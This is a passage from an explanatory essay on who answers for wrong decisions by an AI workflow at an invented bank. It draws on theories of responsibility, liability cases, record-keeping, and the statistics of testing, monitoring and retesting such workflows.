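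The argument for keeping a human approver is that they can stop a letter before it goes out, whereas accountability mostly works after the harm is done. In the worked example, 800 borrowers a year would get a wrong decision if the bank had no clerk. The clerk catches 480 of those errors and misses 320. The FSB's June draft says that human approval of every decision might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. But as the case of Cigna's doctors shows, human approval can offer little protection if nobody checks how the approvers work.

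The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, recommends more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval (The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", arguing that agents do not reason like humans. A clerk who learned what mistakes to expect from colleagues' drafts may therefore look for the wrong ones when checking an agent's work.

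A named manager can answer for the whole process and still require a person to approve some of its decisions. The workflow needs testing even with human approval, because otherwise the bank doesn't know how often the workflow makes errors or what share of them the approvers catch.

Triggers would also give the clerk more time for each refusal. If 30% of the drafts are refusals, the clerk would see 24 a day instead of 80, and could spend 15 minutes on each in a six-hour day. The workflow could grant the other requests without approval, within a fixed limit on the amount and length of relief. Some of those grants would be wrong, but the bank would bear the cost. The bank would still have to plant a wrong refusal among the 24 occasionally, because a clerk can also get used to approving refusals.

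## Who answers for a wrong decision?

The invented bank refused the borrower in March because its prompt misstated the relief policy. The policy grants relief to anyone who lost a job in the past six months, but the prompt says three, and this borrower lost a job in November. When the borrower complains in September, the complaints officer can see from the complete log what went wrong but still has to decide whom to question.

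| Person or group | What they knew in March | What they could change | What the officer can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | What the prompt said, and that a dozen trial replies looked fine | The prompt | Why does it say three months? |
| Head of operations | That the team had a tool that saved time | Whether the team used it, and how many drafts the clerk had to check | Why did nobody compare the prompt with the policy? |
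| Approving clerk | What the letter and the draft said | This one refusal | Did you check the policy? |
| Platform team | Which data and tools the workflow could reach | Permissions and logging | What does the platform record or block? |
| Risk staff | Nothing, because nobody had told them | They could have demanded a test | How do you look for tools that nobody reports? |
| Model supplier | How the model did on general tests | The model | Did an update affect this case? |
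| Board | That the bank encouraged staff to use AI | Budgets, policy and the division of duties | Whose job was it to check such tools? |

The clerk could have stopped this refusal only by remembering a rule that the screen did not show. The supplier is least responsible, because the model followed the instructions it was given.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the same difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually blame whoever is at the top, or everyone together. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that we should judge each official by what that person caused and could have done differently.

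Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people in large organisations are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Thompson also rejects several familiar excuses. A clerk might say that any other clerk would have approved the same draft. That is probably true, but if it excused one clerk it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible.

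The head of operations can be responsible even without knowing the number was wrong. Thompson argues that managers need only foresee that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the particular mistake. Anyone who asks a colleague to condense a long policy into one page should expect an error somewhere on it.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who is responsible for all the bank's wrong refusals, but it is much easier to identify who put the prompt into use without comparing it with the policy.

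Even so, the harm can be greater than everyone's faults combined. A wrong number and a hasty click are small lapses, but together they might cause hundreds of borrowers to be refused in a year. Thompson therefore proposes naming overseers in advance and requiring them to monitor how the organisation works and get its defects fixed. If the same failure happens again, everyone knows whom to blame. He admits that it is ironic to address a problem of many hands by involving more people.

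Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to find in the same person. At the invented bank, the head of operations understands payment relief but benefits from the hours the workflow saves. Risk staff are more independent but may never have read a hardship letter.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome. Builders now start from models that other companies trained, so more people contribute to each system.

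Errors are also easier to excuse when a system has a known accuracy rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can call each missed cancer an expected error. If the hypothetical bank had measured 96% accuracy, it could likewise call any wrong refusal an expected error, even though the mistake in its prompt is an ordinary human one that somebody could fix.

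### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. In Matthias's view, we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for what happens if it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because its behaviour is no longer fixed in advance.

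Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that blaming people for such failures would be unjust, and that since society will not give up these machines, it must find another legal and moral way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

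The workflow does not learn from the letters, and anyone could have found the wrong number by comparing the bank's prompt with the policy, so that mistake is not a gap of this kind. If the prompt were correct but the model misread one letter in a hundred, nobody could have known that it would misread this borrower's letter, so Matthias would have a point about this particular refusal.

Somebody still chose to use the workflow on borrowers and could have measured its error rate first. Matthias writes in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best neither guarantees against errors nor settles who is responsible. He is right about a single error, but statistics still matter when judging the decision to run the risk. A head of operations can be expected to justify the rate if they know that 1% of refusals are wrong, or to explain why they never measured it. The responsibility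 gap then covers only the errors that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

Matthias also argues that supervision by human experts is sometimes impossible, either in principle or for economic reasons. The economic reasons deserve suspicion, because a manager chose to give the clerk 80 drafts a day, and the clerk could check every letter properly with 20.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that a human operator who absorbs the blame protects the automated system rather than a person.

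Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error had caused the accident. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

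At the invented bank, the clerk's name is on the file, so the clerk is the obvious person to blame. If the bank disciplined the clerk but didn't change the prompt, the workflow would keep producing the same wrong refusals under someone else's name.

Some approvers are still responsible for wrong decisions. A clerk who had fifteen minutes for each refusal and the policy on screen, but approved without reading, had real control. Thompson asks whether the person could have acted differently, given the time and information available, which distinguishes this clerk from one who had too little of either. Elish's evidence shows that people sometimes blame someone who had little control, but it comes from a few well-known accidents, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

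One of her cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver seems to have been a crumple zone for Uber, but was also partly at fault. US accident investigators faulted both the driver, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's supervision of its drivers.

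### The organisation usually pays

Courts and tribunals have so far been unsympathetic to organisations that blame their software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay, pointing out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation.

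According to Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt, the customer, did not have to check one part of the site against another.

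The case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. The award was about 650 Canadian dollars, and Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it is also unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. But a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since reached a similar result. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), it held a medical practice liable for misleading statements by its website's chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The judge in the humanities grants case similarly treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own.

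These rulings remove a defence without giving every affected person a claim. Moffatt had relied on a false statement and lost money. The borrower did not rely on any such statement, and the bank's internal policy may not give borrowers an enforceable right to relief. The bank could therefore owe no damages for a wrong refusal, even if the mistake was serious.

If the bank has to pay, it may struggle to recover the money. An American Banker opinion article says that vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees, and that since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, called for a "shared responsibility" model for AI, according to GRC Report's *Top Bank Regulator Hsu Outlines 'Shared Responsibility' Framework to Govern AI Risks*. Cloud providers and their customers already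 divide security duties this way. Such a division would help when a vendor's update breaks a workflow, but the bank would still be responsible for its own prompt.

Regulators can also act when no individual customer has complained. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general said Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group even without intent to discriminate. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, assess their risks and report to the attorney general.

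Earnest used statistical models, not chatbots, but its case is the closest of these to the invented bank's situation because the complaint was partly about missing tests. The case's future influence is uncertain because in November 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its main fair lending regulation. States can still enforce their own laws.

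### The right to a reason

A person who is refused without being given reasons cannot easily tell whether the decision was wrong. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders, including those that use complicated models, to give applicants the specific main reasons for refusing credit or tell them that they can ask for those reasons.

The payment-relief workflow shows how uneven this protection is. Regulation B excludes from "adverse action" anything a lender does to an account because the borrower is behind on it, so borrowers who have missed payments may have no right to reasons under this rule. Borrowers who are up to date but expect trouble have a better argument for that right, because the Act defines credit to include the right to defer payment of a debt. For mortgages, separate federal rules require most loan servicers to explain why they refused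 a modification.

Where the duty applies, the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered. This is hard to ensure with a language model, because the reason it gives may have had nothing to do with the refusal. The bank could avoid the problem by using the model to extract facts from the letter, such as the date the borrower lost the job, and applying the policy to those facts with fixed rules. It would then know which condition the borrower failed. The borrower would read "you lost your job more than three months ago" and could object that the policy says six.

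EU law gives people more protection. The SCHUFA judgment widened the range of decisions that count as solely automated. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. European data protection authorities say that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from these rules, so the clerk's click might not exempt the bank's.

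In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person affected by an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not.

These rights may become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier to rely on the contract exception, even where a human could have made the decision. The UK has already loosened its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions if people can contest them and get human intervention.

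### If the firm is liable, is there still a gap?

A lawyer might argue that it is enough for the bank to answer for what it sends out. The bank has the money to compensate people and the power to reform itself. It can discipline its own staff, and the borrower doesn't need to know which employee typed the wrong number. Thompson acknowledges most of these advantages and accepts that organisations should pay. He objects only to holding *only* organisations responsible.

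Liability may cost too little to change a company's behavior. In the earlier example, 320 wrong decisions go out each year. Suppose all of them are refusals. If 5% of those borrowers complain, the share that Cigna expected to appeal, and each receives the 650 dollars that Moffatt did, the bank pays about 10,000 dollars a year. The workflow probably saves far more than that in salaries. A regulator's case or a class action could increase that amount, but someone has to discover the pattern of wrong refusals first.

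A bank can also pay compensation without learning from its mistake. The head of operations might approve 16 goodwill payments, close the files and leave the prompt unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must compensate whom overlooks other useful parts of responsibility. For the other refused borrowers, the most useful part is having somebody look for them and reopen their cases.

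Liability rules still leave a gap because they help only people who suspect that something went wrong. Wells Fargo's customers could not have known that the bank's tool had overstated a fee they never paid, so they could not complain about the error. The humanities scholars' cancellation letters did not mention ChatGPT. In both cases the organization was answerable in principle, but nobody outside it yet knew enough to challenge how the decision was made.

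### Naming someone in advance

Since 2016, the UK's senior managers regime has put into practice Thompson's idea of naming people in advance. Each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Ireland have similar schemes, but the US has no general equivalent.

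Regulators have applied the regime to at least one technology failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT system, and many could not use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also held TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, responsible despite the supplier's role, and fined him £81,620 for not making sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

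Evidence on the regime's wider effects is thin. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the PRA supervises these firms, which gives them a reason to answer favourably, and the survey did not compare them with similar banks outside the regime. The regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean the regime deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed reducing the regime's administrative burden while keeping personal accountability.

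At the invented bank, the head of operations might be too junior for the regime, so responsibility would fall on an executive who had never heard of the workflow. Ignorance would not automatically excuse the executive. The regulator could ask what they had done to find out about such tools, which is close to Thompson's test. But if the bank named an executive without giving them staff, information or the power to stop a workflow, they would be a crumple zone, blamed for decisions they could not control.

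### The records that make an answer possible

Whoever has to answer for a wrong decision needs evidence from the day it was made. For the payment-relief workflow, the bank would need to keep at least the following.

| Record | What it lets the officer find out |
|---|---|
| The borrower's letter and the account data as they stood that day | Whether the borrower qualified |
| The exact prompt, the policy text retrieved and their version dates | Whether the instructions matched the policy |
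| The model's name, version and settings | Whether a vendor update might have mattered |
| The draft, the final letter and the clerk's changes | What the person contributed |
| Who approved it, and when the draft was opened and sent | Whether the clerk could have read it |
| Which policy condition the borrower failed | What reason to give, and which other refusals to reopen |
| What the workflow changed in the loan system | What the bank has to undo |
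| The workflow's owner, who authorised its use and for what purpose | Whom to ask |

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a similar but longer list for agents that carry out financial transactions. They built a prototype and counted how many of 13 fields it recorded, such as the policy version, the control decision and the outcome. An agent with direct access to the payment system left records with five of the fields, a version that checked the rules in the surrounding software recorded seven, and their full design recorded all 13. The 48 test cases were artificial, and the count measures only whether a field was filled in, not whether its contents were true.

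Gong and colleagues also separate the model's explanation from the official reason for allowing or blocking an action. They keep the explanation because it may help with diagnosis, but fixed rules produce the official reason, a code that someone else can reproduce from the same inputs. They caution that this code explains why the system permitted an action but may not satisfy a legal duty to explain the underlying financial decision. The invented bank would therefore need to record both the policy condition and the clerk's permission to approve.

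Keeping all this creates a privacy risk because hardship letters describe illnesses and divorces. The bank needs to limit who can read the archive and for how long, but deleting it too early is worse for the borrower. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the result, which would have covered the complaint in September.

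### Accident reports

Records help one bank understand its own mistake, but other banks may have the same fault in their prompts. Hsu proposes accident reports for AI agents, similar to those the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes about US plane crashes. His model is the report on TWA flight 514, which crashed in 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The investigators examined the pilot and the air traffic controllers, and also the whole system in which they worked.

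Hsu envisions three stages. AI companies and users would first adopt common practices for reporting incidents. Regulators could then expect independent reviews of severe incidents in their sectors, and permanent investigating bodies might follow. The Federation of American Scientists wants a US federal reporting system because it considers existing public databases too limited in scope and reliability for government use. PYMNTS reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced a bill on reporting high-risk AI incidents to the federal government.

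An investigator would need access that Hsu did not have for his prototype report on PocketOS. The bank holds the prompt, the logs and the letters, and its lawyers may not want to release them while borrowers can sue. In aviation, US law partly addresses this problem by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Wrong decisions are harder to find than plane crashes, because a bank can easily refuse an applicant wrongly without noticing. Banks required to report wrong decisions could report only the ones they had found, so the banks that checked most carefully might report the most and look the worst. Regulators could reduce this problem by also asking each bank how it had checked for them.

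Hsu wants investigators to try to understand what happened instead of assigning blame, because looking for culprits makes them miss the wider causes and exposes them to political pressure. Thompson is wary of that approach and criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for deliberately avoiding individual blame. The commission reported that "information was not shared", which left readers unable to tell who had failed to share it or which office needed to change.

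The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Thompson does not insist on punishment or even on publishing names. He wants investigators to establish who made each decision so they can separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation. A report on the invented bank could state that the builder wrote "three months", that the head of operations put the prompt into use without a comparison, and that the clerk's screen did not show the policy. Another bank could check its own workflow for all three faults without knowing anyone's name.

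## How much testing is enough, and when must it be repeated?

The head of operations at the hypothetical bank can't justify the workflow's error rate until someone has measured it on letters whose correct outcome is known. The bank needs to test more letters if it wants to claim a lower error rate.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the workflow gets a share *p* of letters wrong. If the bank tests it on *n* letters chosen at random, the probability of seeing no errors at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

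(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the error rate were any higher, a test of this size would reveal at least one error more than 95% of the time.

| Letters tested, all correct | Highest error rate the test leaves open | Wrong decisions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
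| 12 | 22% | 4,400 |
| 20 | 14% | 2,800 |
| 100 | 3% | 590 |
| 299 | 1% | 200 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 20 |

The first row shows the employee's initial test on a dozen old letters. A workflow that gets 4% of letters wrong would pass that test 61% of the time and a demonstration of 20 letters 44% of the time. A demonstration is even weaker evidence if the builder picked the letters.

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts. If a test of about 300 letters finds no mistakes, the workflow might still make anywhere from 0 to 200 next year.

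Most tests find errors. Six errors in 300 letters give an estimated error rate of 2%, but the upper bound is about 3.9%, or 780 wrong decisions a year. Each error also increases the number of letters needed to support a given claim. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the bank needs 299 letters with no errors, 473 with one or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying automated control systems, gives corresponding figures of 45, 77 and 105 cases for a less demanding claim, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The bank should choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding letters until the result looks good may get that result by chance.

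For very rare harms, no practical test is large enough. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 letters, the bank would need about 300,000 letters without a single occurrence, or 15 years of its mail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts that ordinary tests work well for common failures but argues that claims about very rare ones need other evidence. If the bank is worried that the workflow might delete a loan record, it can remove the workflow's permission to delete.

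### When the formula does not hold

The formula assumes that the test letters resemble the letters the workflow will receive. A builder who tests only tidy, typed letters learns little about how the workflow handles rambling ones. If the test set has the wrong mix, the bank can correct the result by weighting each type of letter by its share of real requests, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests. Suppose half of the 300 test letters give one reason for hardship, half give several, and all six errors occur in letters with several reasons. The raw error rate is 2%, but the rate for letters with several reasons is 4%. The weighted rate is then 0.4% if those letters make up 10% of real requests and 3.2% if they make up 80%.

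The cases must also be independent. Three hundred versions of one letter with different names are closer to one case than to 300.

A random sample may contain few letters from a small group. If 2% of borrowers write about parental leave, 300 letters will include about six of them. Even if all six answers are correct and the overall result is excellent, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 39%. Drug researchers face the same problem with side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/*n* rule also applies to subgroups by age or gender, where *n* is the number of patients in the subgroup. The bank can deliberately test extra letters from a small group, then give those letters less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

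Testing also requires someone who knows the right answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The bank could have two experienced employees decide each letter separately and a third settle their disagreements. If the first two disagree on 5% of letters, the relief policy is probably unclear, and the bank can't meaningfully claim an error rate of 1% until it clarifies the policy.

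Using another language model to grade the answers is cheap, but it may make the same mistakes as the workflow. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When a model graded less accurate models, it overrated them because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

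Adding graders helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different providers judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

If the workflow gets 12 of 300 letters wrong and the grader makes the same mistake on six of them, the measured error rate will be 2% instead of 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concludes that correcting such a score requires cases labelled by people. In this example, an employee who rechecked 100 of the 294 letters the grader passed would find about two of the six hidden errors, enough to show that the grader can't be trusted on its own.

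### Ten steps at 98% each

A workflow may read a letter, find the account, retrieve the policy, compare the two and draft a reply, and any of these steps can fail. If a workflow has ten steps that each work 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten will work for about 82% of letters (0.98^10). For all ten to work for 98% of letters, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

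Errors may not be independent. If every error falls on the same few letters, perhaps because they are barely legible, the workflow still gets 98% of letters right. If no letter has more than one error, the ten steps spoil 10 × 2% = 20% of letters, leaving 80% right. The share of correct letters is therefore between 80% and 98%, and assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case. A later step may also repair an earlier mistake, for example by rejecting an account number that doesn't match the borrower's name.

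The bank can avoid the uncertainty by testing the whole workflow from letter to reply. Separate results for each step still help show where an error came from.

### Running the same case more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same letter, so one correct answer does not show that the next will be correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar questions. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. From these runs, they calculated how often a model would answer a single question correctly, and how often it would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

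The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right, but averaged 86% when all 16 had to be correct. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be correct.

If all 16 tries had been independent, a model with 97% accuracy would have got every one right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better because they tended to get a particular question either always right or always wrong. Failures on different questions in a group, however, were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a question correctly on all four tries 93.8% of the time. If the four questions in a group were independent, it would have got all of them right on every try 77.4% of the time, and its actual result was 80.5%. This is some evidence that errors can compound almost as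 fast as the simple formula predicts, although the four questions were separate tasks and not steps in one workflow.

For the bank, running 30 letters ten times each is therefore a poor substitute for testing 300 letters. The repeats show how much the answers vary, but they add little evidence about other letters.

These results don't give an error rate for hardship letters, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They also had to discard 115 of 251 groups of questions after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar faults, which suggests that a good test set takes a lot of work.

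Rabanser and colleagues propose a broader set of twelve reliability measures in four groups. The table applies each group to the payment-relief workflow.

| Group | What it measures | A test at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | Run 100 letters five times each and count the decisions that change |
| Robustness | Whether small changes or technical faults cause failures | Reword the prompt without changing its meaning; make the account lookup time out |
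| Predictability | Whether confidence ratings match results | Check whether drafts that the model rates 80% certain are right 80% of the time |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks firm limits, and how serious the results are | Count attempts to change the wrong record or disclose another borrower's data |

One of the consistency measures averages (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. A task that fails every time also scores 1. A workflow that wrongly refuses the same borrower every time would therefore get a perfect score, so the bank has to read this score alongside accuracy.

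Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. The agents generally handled technical faults well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. The best models released since then still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly in *Humanity's First Exam*.

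### Minimum results that no average can offset

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. A workflow that answered 99% of borrowers' letters perfectly and revealed someone else's account details in the other 1% would score well on average, but no bank could accept it.

Hsu and colleagues call such minimum requirements "floors". In their scheme, an agent that fails a safety floor cannot get a reliability profile, however well it performs on average. The bank could set one floor for disclosing personal data and another for accuracy on letters about serious illness. A workflow that was right 98% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on illness would fail if the accuracy floor were above 80%.

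Sample size limits what a test can show about a floor, just as it does for an average. If the bank tests the workflow on 300 letters and finds no disclosure of personal data, it has shown only that disclosures probably affect fewer than 1% of letters. If the floor allows no disclosures at all, the bank also needs a control in the software, such as a lookup that can open only the account of the borrower who wrote the letter.

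### Better than what?

The clerks who used to answer these letters also made mistakes, so a workflow with a 4% error rate may still be an improvement. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, a smaller share than the best models did. If the clerks decided 10% of requests wrongly, rejecting a workflow that gets 4% wrong would leave more borrowers with wrong decisions.

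A fair comparison gives the same letters to the workflow and to clerks who cannot see its drafts. If the true error rates are 4% and 10%, about 280 letters for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. If the rates are 4% and 5%, each would need about 6,700 letters for the same chance, although using the same letters for both reduces the number somewhat. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) compared ways for agents to recover from failures and similarly found that its method would need hundreds or thousands of runs of each option to establish which was best when success rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points.

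A small test can show that the workflow is much worse than the staff, which is often what a bank most needs to know, but it can't show that the workflow is slightly better.

The bank should also compare which borrowers the clerks and the workflow get wrong, as well as how many. Clerks make different mistakes, so one clerk might approve a borrower whom another would wrongly refuse. But if the workflow's prompt says three months where it should say six, the workflow can refuse every borrower affected by that error.

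Simple software is another useful baseline. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* describes how an AI agent can get credit for gains from ordinary automation. When a bank introduces an agent, it often also digitizes its records and adds automatic tests, so comparing the new process with the old manual one credits the agent with those improvements too.

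To illustrate the problem, the paper uses six versions of an artificial credit-scoring model with five planted faults. Ordinary tests without a language model reported three of the faults. A script that only repeated those results also scored three out of five, although it contributed nothing. Improving the ordinary tests to catch a fourth fault raised the script's score to four, though the script had not changed. The paper therefore credits an agent only with faults that the ordinary tests miss. The example shows how the wrong comparison misleads, but the paper has not yet evaluated a real agent, so it does not show whether agents help.

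The same thing could happen with payment relief. Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to handle a request under the old process, three with a new screen that shows the letter, account and policy side by side, and two when the language model also drafts the reply. The project saves three minutes per request, but only one of them comes from the model.

The paper also gives a formula for the time an agent must save to pay for itself:

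*h* = (*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

Here *C* is the agent's additional fixed cost, *N* the number of cases, *c* the additional cost per case apart from staff time, and *r* the cost of an hour of staff time. If the model costs the bank $30,000 a year to test and supervise, plus 10 cents a letter, and staff cost $40 an hour, it must save (1.50 + 0.10)/40 hours, or 2.4 minutes, of staff time on each of the 20,000 letters. The one minute the model actually saves is too little to justify it, though the project's three minutes would apparently have been enough. The time staff spend checking and correcting drafts must also be subtracted from the saving.

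### Running in parallel without effect

Old letters can be a misleading test if the policy or the borrowers have changed since. Before launch, the bank can instead test the workflow on new letters. Clerks decide each request as before, and the software saves its draft where they can't see it. Someone then compares the two decisions.

At 80 letters a day, the bank would collect 300 comparisons in four working days and 3,000 in about eight weeks. The longer test also covers more kinds of letter, such as those that arrive after Christmas or after a local employer closes.

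When the clerk and the workflow disagree, an experienced employee has to decide which was wrong. That employee should also check a sample of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same exception in the policy.

A parallel run is better evidence than the clerk's months of approving drafts. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if a reviewer catches the bad cases, a clean record may reflect the reviewer's work more than the agent's. For the same reason, the bank should score the drafts before anyone edits them.

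A parallel run leaves some things untested. The workflow doesn't write to the loan system during the run, so the bank has to test those actions on a copy of the system. The clerks can't see the workflow's drafts, so the bank needs the planted errors described earlier to test how well they would catch mistakes. Because only the clerks' decisions take effect, the bank also never finds out how borrowers would have fared under the workflow's decisions. After the parallel run, the bank could start by using the workflow for a small share of requests, so that a problem the run missed would affect fewer people.

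### Checking a sample after launch

Once the workflow is in use, the bank can have someone decide a random sample of requests again without seeing the original outcome. Checking five requests a day, at five minutes each, takes 25 minutes a day and covers about 100 requests a month.

Suppose the normal error rate is 2%, and the bank investigates whenever a month's sample contains six or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in five years. If the error rate rose to 8%, the sample would trigger one within a month about 82% of the time, but by then the bank would have sent about 130 wrong decisions. Monitoring by sample therefore works better for slow changes, such as new kinds of hardship, than for sudden ones that the bank could have tested in advance.

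The bank should also work out how many failures an acceptable rate would produce in total. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that even at a 0.5% failure rate, 1,000 unattended actions produce five failures on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

### Which changes call for which tests

A test result applies to the workflow as it was on the day of the test. Hsu and colleagues propose giving each result an expiry date and a list of changes that would end its validity sooner. They distinguish changes that invalidate the whole result, changes that require only partial retesting, and changes that don't affect the claim the result supports. The whole result would normally become invalid if the workflow gained new access to data, began taking a more consequential type of action or lost an important control, or if a change of model or surrounding software could alter the behaviour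 tested.

For the payment-relief workflow, the retests could look like this:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | The fixed set of old letters, with extra letters about the rule that changed |
| The relief policy | First update the correct answers, then run the letters again |
| The language model or the software around it | The whole fixed set with repeated runs, each minimum result, and a short parallel run |
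| A new tool or permission | Everything the login can now do, including actions the workflow should never take |
| A new use or group of borrowers | A new random sample, because the old letters no longer represent the work |
| Clerks stop correcting drafts | The accuracy of the raw drafts, and how many planted errors clerks catch |
| No known change, but a year has passed | A sample of recent letters |

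A workflow needs retesting when the software around the model changes, as well as when the model itself changes, because Lu and colleagues found an 11-point gap between two products running the same model. They also found that average scores ranged from 62 out of 100 on technology research to 30 on human resources. A bank that moved its workflow from payment relief to sorting job applications therefore could not rely on the old test result.

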